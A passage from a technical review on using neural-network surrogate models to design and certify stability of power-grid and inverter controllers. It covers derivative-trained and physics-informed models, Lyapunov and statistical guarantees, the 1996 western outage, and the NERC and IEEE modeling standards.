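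On CartPole, a harder task, derivative training gave lower prediction errors but higher Jacobian errors than a method that builds the network from the Jacobians by tensor decomposition. The tensor method's controller was close to ideal by the third round, while the derivative-trained one remained far behind. Rochkoulets and colleagues take this as a sign that accurate Jacobians matter for planning. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two networks also had different activation functions and the planner compared random plans without using gradients. *Differentiable Information Enhanced Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues more directly that a method which differentiates through a learned model needs a model trained on derivatives, especially over long trajectories.

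### Penalising badly behaved Jacobians

An engineer without reference derivatives can still discourage implausible derivatives by penalising steep slopes. This suppresses ripples in the surrogate and makes it easier to optimise, as Moore and colleagues showed with smoothed networks for walking robots. But the penalty contains no information about the true slope, so it also flattens the steep response of a fast voltage controller.

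Qu and colleagues penalise instability instead, in the form of eigenvalues of I + Δt J above 1 in absolute value (J is the surrogate's Jacobian). For an oscillation with eigenvalue λ and damping ratio ζ, this means that the model avoids the penalty only if

ζ ≥ Δt |λ| / 2

The threshold is above zero, so the penalty also affects some stable oscillations. With Δt = 1 millisecond, the sampling interval of their data, a 10 Hz oscillation needs a damping ratio of at least 0.031 to avoid the penalty. With the 10-microsecond step of the EMT simulation that produced the data, the threshold is a hundred times lower. Kang and colleagues' lightly damped generator has a damping ratio of 0.017. With 20-millisecond steps, its threshold would be 0.029, so even a perfect model of it would be penalized. Training would have to raise the model's damping by 73% to avoid the penalty.

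A real instability is at greater risk of being lost from the model, because missing it may barely increase the training error. Qu and colleagues train on windows of 26 samples, about 25 milliseconds. Suppose an inverter's oscillation grows at 0.5 per second. If a model predicts that it decays at 0.5 per second, the predicted amplitude is only 2.5% too small at the end of such a window. After five seconds, the two amplitudes would differ by a factor of about 150. A modest penalty could therefore turn growth into decay with little increase in training error.

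This danger is limited to the inverter's own dynamics. An instability within the inverter's controls may not appear when engineers connect the surrogate to a grid model, but an instability between the inverter and a weak grid still can, because the terminal voltage is an input to the surrogate.

Qu and colleagues report a damping score of 0.85, which means the surrogate's decay rates differed from those of the EMT simulation by about 15%. They compared several network designs, and the best had less than half the squared prediction error of a neural ODE of similar size. They did not train a model without the penalty, so the penalty's effect on the damping is unknown. The penalty also does not constrain the derivatives with respect to the inputs, so a surrogate in which a set-point acts in the wrong direction could incur no penalty.

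### Exact equations with unknown parameters

Kang and colleagues kept the swing equation and learned only the inertia M and damping D. With clean data from a lightly damped generator, the errors were 0.002% in inertia and 0.9% in damping. The damping error rose to 4.9% with 1% noise and 23% with 5% noise.

The approach assumes that the equation is complete. Suppose the example generator also has a governor, a controller that lowers the turbine's power when the rotor speeds up:

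0.5 p' = −p − 0.1 ω

Here p is the change in power, which follows the speed with a lag of half a second. For small deviations, the system now has one real eigenvalue, −1.57, and a pair at −0.46 ± 1.53i. Once the fast part has died out, the remaining swing looks exactly like that of a generator without a governor, so an engineer who compared only the later swings would see a perfect fit. But the only parameters that reproduce this swing are M = 0.157 and D = 0.146, whereas the true values are 0.2 and 0.1. The estimated inertia is 21% too low and the damping 46% too high, so the entry 1/M in B is 27% too large.

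Kang and colleagues also build in the assumption that inertia and damping (D) are both positive, by writing each as ln(1 + e^θ) and training θ. Inertia is always positive, but damping may not be, because D includes everything that adds energy to the swing or removes it. A fast voltage regulator can make D negative. The model's estimate of D would then be close to zero, however quickly the real oscillation grows. Letting D take either sign would avoid this.

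### Neural corrections to a nominal model

For inverters with secret controls, engineers can start from a generic model and let a network learn the difference. The derivatives then add up:

∂f̂/∂x = ∂f_nominal/∂x + ∂f_network/∂x

If the generic model is nearly right and the correction it needs is smooth, the network has little to learn. But any error in the network's slope is added in full to the hybrid model's derivative, so a ripple in the network's output distorts the derivative as much as it would in a purely neural model. This may be why the hybrid model of Zheng and colleagues predicted trajectories so well but had accurate eigenvalues only after derivative training.

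Kwon and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a grid-forming inverter. Their model has 24 internal variables, four of which follow the generic equations for the angle, frequency and voltage control. They used control parameters in those equations that were off by 20% in either direction, and trained the model on 2,000 runs with sudden changes in load. In a separate test system, the model's voltage error was 0.004 per unit, compared with 0.006 for a recurrent network without physics. Its frequency error was 0.0022 Hz, compared with 0.0058 Hz.

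These figures don't show how much the physics contributed, because the recurrent network differed from Kwon and colleagues' model in its whole design, and they did not compare their model with the generic equations alone or with a neural ODE without them. The "proprietary" inverter in the test had the assumed control structure and differed only in its parameters, whereas a real product might have an extra control loop or a different current limit. The training runs varied only the load, so they contain little information about how the inverter responds to its set-points.

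### Models that conserve or lose energy

Another option is to assume only that the system cannot create energy. A port-Hamiltonian model has the form

x' = (J − R) ∇H + G u

H is the stored energy, and J, which here is not a Jacobian, moves energy between parts of the system without loss. R describes friction and other losses, and G describes how inputs supply energy. J satisfies Jᵀ = −J, and R is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. With no input, these conditions give

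H' = −∇Hᵀ R ∇H ≤ 0

The example generator fits this form. With constant mechanical power,

H = (M/2) ω² − (E V / X) cos δ − P_m δ

J − R = [0, 1/M; −1/M, −D/M²]

Multiplying J − R by the gradient of H recovers the swing equation. At an equilibrium, A is the product of J − R and the matrix of second derivatives of H. In the example, the second-derivative matrix has diagonal entries 0.4 and 0.2, and A is the familiar [0, 1; −2, −0.5].

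If H has a minimum with positive curvature at the equilibrium, the structure prevents the false instabilities that Zheng and colleagues found in their learned inverter models, because no eigenvalue of A can have a positive real part. But R can be any size, so the damping can still be wrong by any factor. The structure also doesn't fix the sign of G, which plays the role of B.

*Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes the learned energy convex, like a bowl. When losses act in every direction, the model returns to a single equilibrium from any starting point. With weaker losses, its motion still stays bounded. A generator's energy, however, curves downwards once the rotor angle passes 90 degrees, and after a severe fault the rotor can slip out of step with the grid. A convex model would wrongly predict that the rotor stays near its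 equilibrium after any fault.

*Structure- and Stability-Preserving Learning of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nghiem, 2026) allows several stable equilibria, provided the engineer knows where they are. In a grid they move, and raising the example generator's power from 0.3 to 0.4 shifts its resting angle from 37 to 53 degrees. The design also shows how a model can guarantee stability and still have a useless derivative. Nguyen and colleagues multiply a positive network by a fixed function that is 0 at the equilibrium and 1 outside a small region around it. With their example function, the learned energy rises with the fourth power of the distance from the equilibrium. Its second derivatives there are zero, so A is also zero and gives LQR no information about the dynamics near the equilibrium. Their more general version adds a learned term that can restore the curvature.

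Energy-based models also have limits. *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that training takes disproportionately more computation as the number of states grows, and that its method requires measurements of every state, which an inverter's manufacturer rarely provides. The assumption about energy can also be false, because an inverter draws power from a battery or a solar array and its software can feed some of that power into an oscillation. A model without an input for that power source would have to represent this as a negative loss, which the condition on R forbids.

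The same structure can serve as a target for a controller. Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2025), in *Interconnection and Damping Assignment Passivity-Based Control Using Sparse Neural ODEs*, learn an energy function and a loss matrix for the closed loop and derive the control law from them. In their example, a microscopic actuator, the input acts on only one of three states. The real closed loop therefore differs from the target by a leftover term, and the target's stability does not guarantee that the real loop is stable. Their training also did not force the losses to be positive. One learned loss coefficient is −0.18 + 0.33 Q, which is negative when the electric charge Q is below about 0.55.

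### Physics in the loss function

PINNs can violate their equations slightly, but they can also satisfy them and still be wrong. Nosrati, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Modal–Augmented Chebyshev Physics–Informed Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Power Systems*, tested several designs on one generator connected to a large grid. The networks received the mechanical power P and the time t, and predicted the rotor angle over 20 seconds. The average errors over five training runs were:

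| Model | Angle | Speed | Largest error in initial speed (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PINN | 1.59% | 5.26% | 0.024 |
| Chebyshev network | 3.14% | 13.58% | 0.098 |
| Standard PINN plus linear response | 0.97% | 2.77% | 0.001 |
| Chebyshev network plus linear response | 0.29% | 0.99% | 0.001 |

The Chebyshev network, which uses learned polynomials instead of fixed activation functions, reached the lowest training loss of all the designs but had the largest errors. The loss did not specify the initial speed, so the network learned a different motion that also satisfied the swing equation. Its largest error was almost as big as the true initial speed of 0.1 radians per second. The derivatives are wrong too, because the network's initial speed changes with the power P, although a change in power cannot alter the speed instantly.

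More data at the lowest and highest power barely improved the standard PINN, because they provide little information about the powers in between. Checking the equation at ten times as many points reduced its angle error only to 1.00%. Lower damping made the errors worse. Starting from the exact solution of the linearised equation and letting the network learn a correction that begins at zero did work. But this solution comes from A, which requires knowing the inertia, the damping and the grid connection. A designer who knows these can write down A and B without a network.

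Other studies find the same gap between the loss and the error. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) describes a phase of training in which the loss is almost zero while the error is still large, and an optimiser can stop there. In *Physics-Informed Neural ODEs with Scale-Aware Residuals for Learning Stiff Biophysical Dynamics* (2025), a PINN predicted that a nerve cell would settle near rest instead of firing repeatedly. Staying at an equilibrium satisfies the equations exactly, for a generator as well as a nerve cell. Nerve cells, like inverters, combine very fast and slow processes, which makes such failures more likely.

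PINNs do better when they predict one step from the current state and action. In *Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Cestero Portu, Delle Femine and colleagues (2025) trained one on the equations of a small simulated distribution grid, without recorded data. Its mean squared error was 0.32, compared with 1.39 for XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method. The PINN was slightly less accurate in extreme conditions. The states were voltages, power flows and battery charge, and did not include rotor swings or inverter controls. The equations in the loss matched those in the simulator.

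Cestero Portu and colleagues compared the models' predictions but did not test their derivatives. XGBoost explained 99.89% of the variance in the test data, slightly more than the PINN's 99.85%. But XGBoost normally combines decision trees, and a standard decision tree predicts a constant value within each region of its inputs, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Such a model can predict the next state of a grid very well without providing a usable A or B.

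A PINN can also learn sensitivities from the equations alone. If the network takes the set-point u as an input, the violation of the equation is r = ∂x̂/∂t − f(x̂, u). Differentiating r with respect to u gives

∂r/∂u = s' − (∂f/∂x) s − ∂f/∂u

Setting this to zero gives the trajectory sensitivity equation, so penalising ∂r/∂u trains the sensitivities without extra simulations. *Gradient-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Power Systems Operational Support* (2022) applied this general type of loss, which penalises derivatives of r, to a single generator. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) finds that such a loss lets PINNs train reliably with fewer points, at about twice the computation per step, but does not solve the difficulties of training on equations with very fast and slow parts. A more basic obstacle for proprietary inverters is that the penalty requires the function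 f, which the manufacturer keeps secret.

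## Can stability be proved despite the remaining error?

Stability can be proved, but every proof about a real system assumes a limit on how far the surrogate is from that system, and analysing the surrogate alone can't establish this limit. Rigorous checks of nonlinear closed loops have handled systems with up to about eight states, while the inverter of Zheng and colleagues has 13. Some neural controllers have a structure that guarantees stability for a whole class of grids, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the surrogate, provided that the real grid belongs to the class. Statistical guarantees assume less about the physics, but they apply to the controller that was running when engineers collected the data, which is usually not the controller they go on to design.

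### The surrogate's loop and the real loop

Most stability proofs use a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If V falls along every motion, the system returns to the equilibrium. Under a given controller, V changes in the real system at the rate

V' = ∇V · f̂ + ∇V · (f − f̂)

A stability proof for the surrogate shows that the first term is negative, but a proof for the real system must also show that the sum stays negative when the second term, which can be as large as ‖∇V‖ ‖f − f̂‖, is added.

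In *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, Pauli and Barreau (2026) make the first proof automatic. They take a closed loop with known equations and construct a surrogate by removing any motion that would stop V from falling at a chosen rate. This surrogate is stable whatever the weights of their networks, even before training. The actual loop is guaranteed to be stable only if the removed part stays below a margin everywhere outside a small region around the equilibrium. The designer has to verify this condition after training. Both of their test systems have two states.

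The bound on f − f̂ can come from three sources. If the reference is a simulator whose equations are available, software can bound the difference over a whole region, though the proof then covers only the simulator, not the plant. If the simulator's code is hidden, engineers can only sample it, and they have to assume a degree of smoothness to extend the bound to points between the samples. Statistical methods can instead give a bound that holds with a stated probability.

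### One gain for a whole set of models

For linear models, a designer can treat the true A and B as unknown members of a set and look for one gain K that stabilises all of them. With V = xᵀPx, this requires

(A − BK)ᵀ P + P (A − BK) ≺ 0

for every A and B in the set, where ≺ 0 means that all eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix are negative. P and K multiply each other here, which makes the search hard. Substituting Y = P⁻¹ and L = KY turns the condition into

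A Y + Y Aᵀ − B L − Lᵀ Bᵀ ≺ 0

This is a linear matrix inequality, which standard software can solve efficiently. It is also linear in A and B, so if the set is a box, checking its corners is enough.

Suppose the designer of the example generator knows the form of the swing equation but trusts its three coefficients only to within 50%. The stiffness entry of A then lies between −1 and −3, the damping entry between −0.25 and −0.75, and the entry in B between 2.5 and 7.5. The ideal LQR gain, (9.608, 3.622), passes at all eight corners with

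V = 60 Δδ² + 6 Δδ ω + ω²

It therefore stabilises every generator in the box, even one whose coefficients drift within these limits during operation.

A designer who used only the size of the error could not prove stability for any gain. At a corner of the box, the error in A has a norm of 1.03, and errors up to this size include one that replaces the 1 in the top row of A with 0. No gain could stabilise this hypothetical generator, because its angle would never change. The resolvent test was too strict for the same reason.

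Using corners becomes impractical for larger systems because each uncertain entry doubles the number of corners. An inverter model with 13 states has 169 entries in A alone. For such systems, designers describe the set by an ellipsoid or a norm, which is easier to compute with but includes more systems that cannot occur. Schoellig and colleagues list both descriptions as the usual result of fitting a linear model by regression. For neural networks, they list bounds based on assumed regularity, such as a limit on slopes.

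Matrix inequalities can also be used to prove stability for a system with a neural controller. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) separates the controller's activation functions from its weights and assumes only that each function's graph lies between two straight lines. For tanh, these can be the horizontal axis and the line y = x. The proof is conservative because it must hold for every function between the lines, including many very different from tanh.

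### Lyapunov functions with room for error

*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to nonlinear surrogates. One network learns the vector field from samples, and another learns the Lyapunov function V and is trained together with the controller. Training aims to make V fall faster than β in the surrogate. If it does, and the slope of V never exceeds G, then V also falls in the real system wherever the surrogate's error ‖f − f̂‖ is below β/G.

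To bound the error between samples, they assume that f can't change faster than a known rate K_f. Software computes a similar limit K_f̂ for the network. If every state and input lies within a distance r of a sample, and the error at the samples is at most e₀, then

‖f − f̂‖ ≤ K_f r + e₀ + K_f̂ r

The three terms cover the change in the real system between the new point and the sample, the network's error at the sample, and the change in the network between the same two points. For an inverted pendulum, K_f = 33, K_f̂ = 634, r = 0.00005 and e₀ = 0.005, so the error is at most 0.038. With G = 0.51, this error can raise V at a rate of at most 0.0196, just under the chosen β of 0.02.

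The network's slope limit makes up 83% of this error bound and is 19 times the true system's limit. The software gives only an upper limit, so the network may be less steep than this. A smoother network would need far fewer samples. Placing a sample within 0.00005 of every state in the test region would take more than six billion samples if they covered only the inputs that this controller chooses, and more than 10¹⁵ if they covered all permitted inputs. Zhou and colleagues used 9 million for a simpler oscillator without an input. They confirmed that all three of their Lyapunov functions work for the true equations, so the conclusions hold in these examples, but collecting the required data is infeasible for an inverter simulated in EMT detail.

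The method also needs derivatives near the equilibrium. V has its minimum there, so its slope and its rate of decrease both shrink to zero, and no positive β is small enough. A proof of convergence requires the error to shrink at least in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium, which amounts to a bound on the error in the closed-loop Jacobian. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that A and B are known exactly, but an engineer who needs a surrogate because the equipment's details are secret doesn't have them.

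A solver called dReal then checks the inequality for V by searching for a counterexample. It divides the region into boxes and computes an interval for each box that is guaranteed to contain the expression's values there. If the whole interval satisfies the condition, dReal discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, reduce the number of boxes by also using limits on the second and third derivatives of V. They let the error bound vary with the state, so a designer can use a tight bound where the model is good and a loose one where it is poor. The table gives the time needed to prove that V falls, using a small network for V:

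| System | States | Their method on a graphics processor | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds | finished in two of four trials |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 13 seconds | over 4 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8 minutes | over 6 hours |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | over 12 hours |

Going from six states to eight multiplied the time by 68, or by about eight for each added state. At that rate, a system with 13 states would take around 40 years. This estimate is rough because the systems differ in more than their number of states, but faster processors alone seem unlikely to reduce the time to a practical length.

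The certificates don't have to be very conservative. For the pendulum, Wei and colleagues proved that the system stays within a region covering 72–75% of the state space they considered, compared with 23% for LQR. If the disturbance persists, however, they prove only that the state ends up near the equilibrium. A designer can expect no more than this if the surrogate has a constant error, because such an error moves the real system's resting point. In a grid, the corresponding claim would be that frequency settles within a narrow band around its nominal value.

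Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, don't assume that A and B are known, but they do assume a list of functions that contains every term in the true equations. The unknown coefficients multiply these terms. Noise in the measured derivatives leaves a whole set of possible coefficients, and a single V and controller have to work for all of them. Their condition is

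2 V'_fit + c ‖∇V Δ‖² + ‖w‖² / c < 0

V'_fit is the rate of change of V in the fitted model, Δ limits the total noise, and w depends on the state and the recorded data. For any positive number c, the last two terms together are at least as large as any change the noise could cause in 2V'. Training sets c along with the networks. Near the equilibrium, a matrix inequality covers every linear model consistent with the data.

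For a pendulum, 50 samples were enough to prove stability, far fewer than the approach of Zhou and colleagues needed. More samples make the proof harder to obtain because the assumed total noise grows with each one, and Hu and colleagues could certify the pendulum with up to 1,000 samples. Their largest examples have three states and used noise-free data. The proof near the equilibrium also has a gap, because it needs the largest curvature of the dynamics in a small region, but the researchers use the largest value at sampled points. The true maximum could lie between those points.

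### Bounding a network's slopes over a region

Software can bound a network's derivatives over a region in much the same way as its outputs. Take the small network g(x) = tanh(3x) − tanh(2x), with x between 0 and 0.5. The slope of the first part lies between 0.54 and 3, and that of the second between 0.84 and 2. Subtracting these ranges bounds the slope of g between −1.46 and 2.16, while its true range is −0.30 to 1. The bound is loose because it combines the largest slope of one part with the smallest slope of the other, which occur at different x. Splitting the interval in half and repeating the calculation narrows the bound to −1.03 to 1.43, and further splits narrow it more.

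An engineer could use such bounds to show that a surrogate's damping entry stays positive over a whole range of operating points, including those between the test points. The bounds could also define the set of matrices for a robust design, but the engineer would have to widen that set to account for the difference between the network and the plant.

When the true equation is known, bounds on a PINN's derivatives can establish that the PINN is accurate. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) introduces ∂-CROWN, which bounds a network's partial derivatives over a region and uses those bounds to limit how much the network can violate the equation there. Training checks the violation only at sampled points. *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) converts the violation into a bound on the solution's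 error for most linear ordinary differential equations and some nonlinear ones.

For the linearised example generator, this conversion is short enough to do by hand. Suppose a PINN starts from the exact state, takes its speed from the slope of its angle, and violates the equation for ω' by at most 0.001 radians per second squared. The angle error at any time is then at most

0.001 × coth(πζ / (2√(1 − ζ²))) / ω_n²

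which is 0.0018 radians. A constant violation of the same size would shift the angle by 0.0005 radians in the long run, so the worst case, a violation that oscillates in step with the generator, is 3.6 times as bad. For the lightly damped generator, this ratio rises to 37.

*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) gives rigorous upper and lower bounds on solutions of nonlinear equations, including solutions that become infinite in finite time. These results concern how well a network solves a given equation, and don't show that a controlled system is stable or that the equation describes the plant.

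Some of the largest verified networks for grids perform tasks without a feedback loop. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) verified classifiers that label operating points as safe or unsafe, with small-signal stability as one of the safety criteria, for systems with up to 162 buses. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a binary variable can represent it exactly, and an optimiser can find every range of inputs that receives a given label. This proves how the classifier labels a region, but the label can still be wrong.

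*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) ran such checks over 100 times faster than a leading commercial optimiser by using α,β-CROWN, a tool that propagates bounds through a network. However, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes that exact methods typically work only after training, for moderately sized networks and linear constraints. The 162 buses aren't comparable with the eight states of the robot arm, because a classifier makes a single calculation, whereas a closed loop feeds each result into the next calculation.

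### Controllers that are stable by structure

Some controllers need no bound on the surrogate's error, because their form makes them stable for every system in a class. Suppose a battery next to the example generator absorbs power u(ω) when the rotor runs fast and supplies it when the rotor runs slow. The swing equation becomes

M ω' = P_m − (E V / X) sin δ − D ω − u(ω)

The energy function H of the port-Hamiltonian model then changes at the rate

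H' = −D ω² − ω u(ω)

If u is an increasing function that passes through zero at ω = 0, the product ω u(ω) is never negative, so the controller can only remove energy, whatever the values of M, X and P_m. A surrogate with wrong derivatives can make the response slower or more costly, but it can't make the equilibrium unstable. The same calculation works for any number of generators connected by lossless lines.

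*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) builds such functions from ReLU units. For positive ω, the function is a sum of terms s_j max(0, ω − b_j), with the thresholds b_j in increasing order. Its slope after the l-th threshold is s₁ + … + s_l, so keeping every such sum nonnegative ensures that the function never decreases. The trained controllers performed better than conventional linear droop control, while reinforcement learning without the constraint sometimes produced unstable controllers.

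*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies the idea to a controller that also brings the grid to its most economical steady state. *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) adds a penalty based on a learned Lyapunov function during training. The penalty applies only to simulated states, so it doesn't prove stability by itself.

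The price is a restricted choice of controllers. A function of the local frequency alone can't use the rotor angle, as LQR does, or measurements from elsewhere in the grid. On the other hand, it is less vulnerable to a lag in the turbine. LQR made the example generator unstable when the turbine lagged by half a second. Linear feedback from speed alone, u = kω, gives the characteristic equation

T λ³ + (1 + 0.5 T) λ² + (0.5 + 2 T + 5 k) λ + 2 = 0

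which passes the Routh test for every positive lag T and gain k.

The guarantee fails with two lags in a row, one for the valve and one for the steam. If each lag is 0.25 seconds, the loop is unstable for any k above about 1.9, and the LQR design's gain on speed is 3.6. A battery inverter responds much faster than a turbine, so it probably fits the assumptions better. Line losses also make stability harder to prove. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* that finding energy functions for grids with such losses remains an unsolved problem, even for simple models.

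Wang and colleagues therefore learn the energy function from data, together with a supply rate that limits how fast the stored energy can grow for a given state and input. The controller picks the input that makes this limit as low as possible. If the limit is then negative at every state except the equilibrium, the system is stable. They tested the method on a grid with four converters that imitate synchronous generators. Learning these functions directly from measurements avoids the error of a separate surrogate. However, training penalises violations of the theorem's conditions only at the recorded states, so the conditions might fail between them.

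### What a statistical guarantee promises

Sampling can support a limited claim even when a full proof is infeasible. *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) trains networks to recognise stable grids, searches random operating points for counterexamples and retrains on any it finds. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses a similar procedure and calls a condition "almost certainly valid" if the search finds no counterexamples. If N fresh samples contain no counterexample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/N of all points drawn in the same way are counterexamples, or 0.03% for 10,000 samples. This doesn't rule out a small cluster of failures, which could lie where the grid is close to its stability limit.

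Conformal prediction applies similar reasoning to model error. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) describes the procedure. Engineers run the real system n times under a fixed controller, from randomly chosen starting states, and record the largest error ‖f − f̂‖ in each run. They sort these n values from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. In a new run under the same conditions, the error stays below this value with a probability of at least 1 − α. A designer can use this value as the error bound in a Lyapunov proof, which then holds with the same probability.

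This requires no assumption about smoothness and works for any surrogate. But it takes at least 99 runs for a 99% guarantee and 999 for 99.9%, which is slow with EMT simulations. The probability is also an average over the starting states and faults in the sample. If severe faults make up 1% of the runs, a 99% guarantee could fail for all of them.

The guarantee no longer applies once the designer uses the bound to build a new controller, because the new controller takes the system to different states and applies different inputs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues illustrate this with a system that is modeled as x' = u but actually follows x' = −(1 + x)u. The state x has to stay above zero. During calibration the input is a small negative constant, so x rises and every run is safe. When x is near zero, the new controller follows the model and applies a positive input to raise x, but this input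 lowers x and drives it out of the safe range.

The error at that moment is at least twice the calibrated bound. A larger safety margin makes the failure worse, because the controller then pushes harder in the wrong direction. The cause is a derivative with the wrong sign, which calibration with a constant input could not reveal.

One response is to give more weight to calibration runs that resemble those under the new controller. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to evaluate in practice when there are many variables. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the possible inputs to its predictor into regions and calculates a separate error bound for each, with an allowance for shifts within a region. It assumes that the error at a given state has the same distribution whichever controller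 is running.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead change the controller in small steps and collect new data after each one. Before each step, they calculate how much the model error could grow and enlarge the bound accordingly, so the guarantee still holds for the updated controller. This calculation depends on how sensitive the closed loop's trajectories are to changes in the controller. If the plant's equations are unknown, the designer presumably has to assume a limit on this sensitivity or measure it.

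## What should be tested before such a controller acts on a real grid?

Engineers should first check the surrogate's predictions and derivatives under the conditions the controller will create, then test the whole control loop in detailed simulations and on real hardware. After that, the controller can run on the grid without acting, and later with limited power and a fallback. Several of these steps are established practice for conventional plants, but checking the derivatives is still a proposal. The North American modeling standards set no limit on derivative errors. Australia's guidelines come close because they limit errors in a generator's frequency response and damping.

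### What wrong models have already cost

On August 10, 1996, the grid of western North America split into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost 30,390 megawatts. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reconstruct the event in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*. A line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and flashed over, shifting its 1,300 megawatts onto other lines. Two of these failed about five minutes later, and faulty protection began to disconnect thirteen generators at the McNary power plant. Power then swung back and forth across the region about every four seconds. About 75 seconds after the first generator tripped, the lines between Oregon and California opened and the grid broke up.

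Kosterev and colleagues simulated the same events with the planners' standard model, which predicted stable, well-damped swings. In the recordings, the damping ratio started near zero and fell to −7.62%, at which each swing is about 60% larger than the one before. The simulated drop in frequency was only 60% of the real one.

They needed five changes to reproduce the outage. They added the detailed controls of a long direct-current link, the automatic system that raised output at several dams, and the voltage controls of nearby plants. They also stopped large steam turbines from responding to the drop in frequency, because many such turbines don't respond for minutes. The simulation still had too much damping, so they replaced the simple model of customer demand with one that included motors. The result was close to the recordings:

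| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Corrected simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After the dams raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

Planners had no warning that the swings could grow because their models were wrong, although these errors did not start the outage. Most of the corrections were to control loops that the model lacked or oversimplified, much like the turbine lag missing from the example generator. The change to modeled customer demand is the least certain, because Kosterev and colleagues made it to improve the fit to this one event.

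After the outage, western power plants had to undergo baseline performance tests, with updates every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Inverters have since created a similar problem. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* puts the lost output at nearly 15,000 megawatts, about 10,000 of it between 2020 and 2024, and lists poor modeling among the contributing causes.

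Planning studies did not predict these events. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) reports that NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. This matters because engineers usually train and audit neural surrogates against simulators, and a surrogate that matches every derivative of a simulator can still be wrong about the plant.

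### What the North American rules require

In 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) directed NERC in Order 901 to write new standards for inverter-based resources. FERC approved five of them in February 2026 (*Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards*). Two concern the accuracy of dynamic models. MOD-026-2 covers models of individual plants and similar equipment, and MOD-033-3 covers a planner's model of its part of the grid.

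MOD-026-2 became mandatory on April 1, 2026, according to GE Vernova's *NERC MOD-026-2 requirements*, although owners can comply in phases. FERC's order defines model verification as checking a model's structure and parameters against the equipment's documentation. Model validation means comparing simulation results with measurements.

The August 2025 draft of the standard, NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), requires owners to supply comparisons of the model with a staged test or a real disturbance, one for voltage or reactive power and one for frequency or active power. For inverters, they must also compare an EMT model's response to large disturbances with a hardware test. The seven requirements set no numerical limit on the mismatch, and planners can add their own acceptance criteria.

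Owners of older plants don't have to supply an EMT model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six grid operators asked FERC to remove this exception because it would leave them to find models of equipment they don't own. FERC kept it, reasoning that building such a model without the manufacturer could require stress tests that endanger the grid, and that few plants would qualify. For plants that do qualify, a generic EMT model may be the only reference available, and an audit against a generic model is weak evidence about the actual plant.

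MOD-033-3 requires planners to compare their dynamic model with a real event at least every 24 months. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2021-01 System Model Validation with IBRs* (2025) lets them choose the method. It suggests plotting the simulation and the recording on the same graph and judging by eye whether they are similar, or checking that the rise times differ by no more than 20%. It also says that an initial simulation of a disturbance should show oscillations that die out acceptably. This last check is a reasonable way to catch mistakes in the set-up, but an accurate simulation of the 1996 outage would fail it because the real oscillations did not die out.

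Both standards therefore compare responses rather than derivatives, but a response can contain information about a derivative. If a staged test changes a set-point by a small step, the change in output divided by the step size approximates a trajectory sensitivity. A recording of a distant fault contains much less information about the set-point's effect.

IEEE 2800 sets minimum technical requirements for large inverter-based plants. IEEE (2026) published the accompanying test procedures, IEEE 2800.2, on June 30, 2026. They cover how to test and model a plant to show that it meets those requirements, not how to check the derivatives of a model used to design its controller. The procedures are only recommendations, written with "should" instead of "shall" (IEEE, *P2800.2 WG Mtg 2022 02 17 Minutes*, 2022). IEEE PES's *Inverter-based resources standards in electric power grids* (2026) suggests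 that they could still support compliance with NERC's mandatory standard on how inverters ride through disturbances.

### Australia's limits on frequency response

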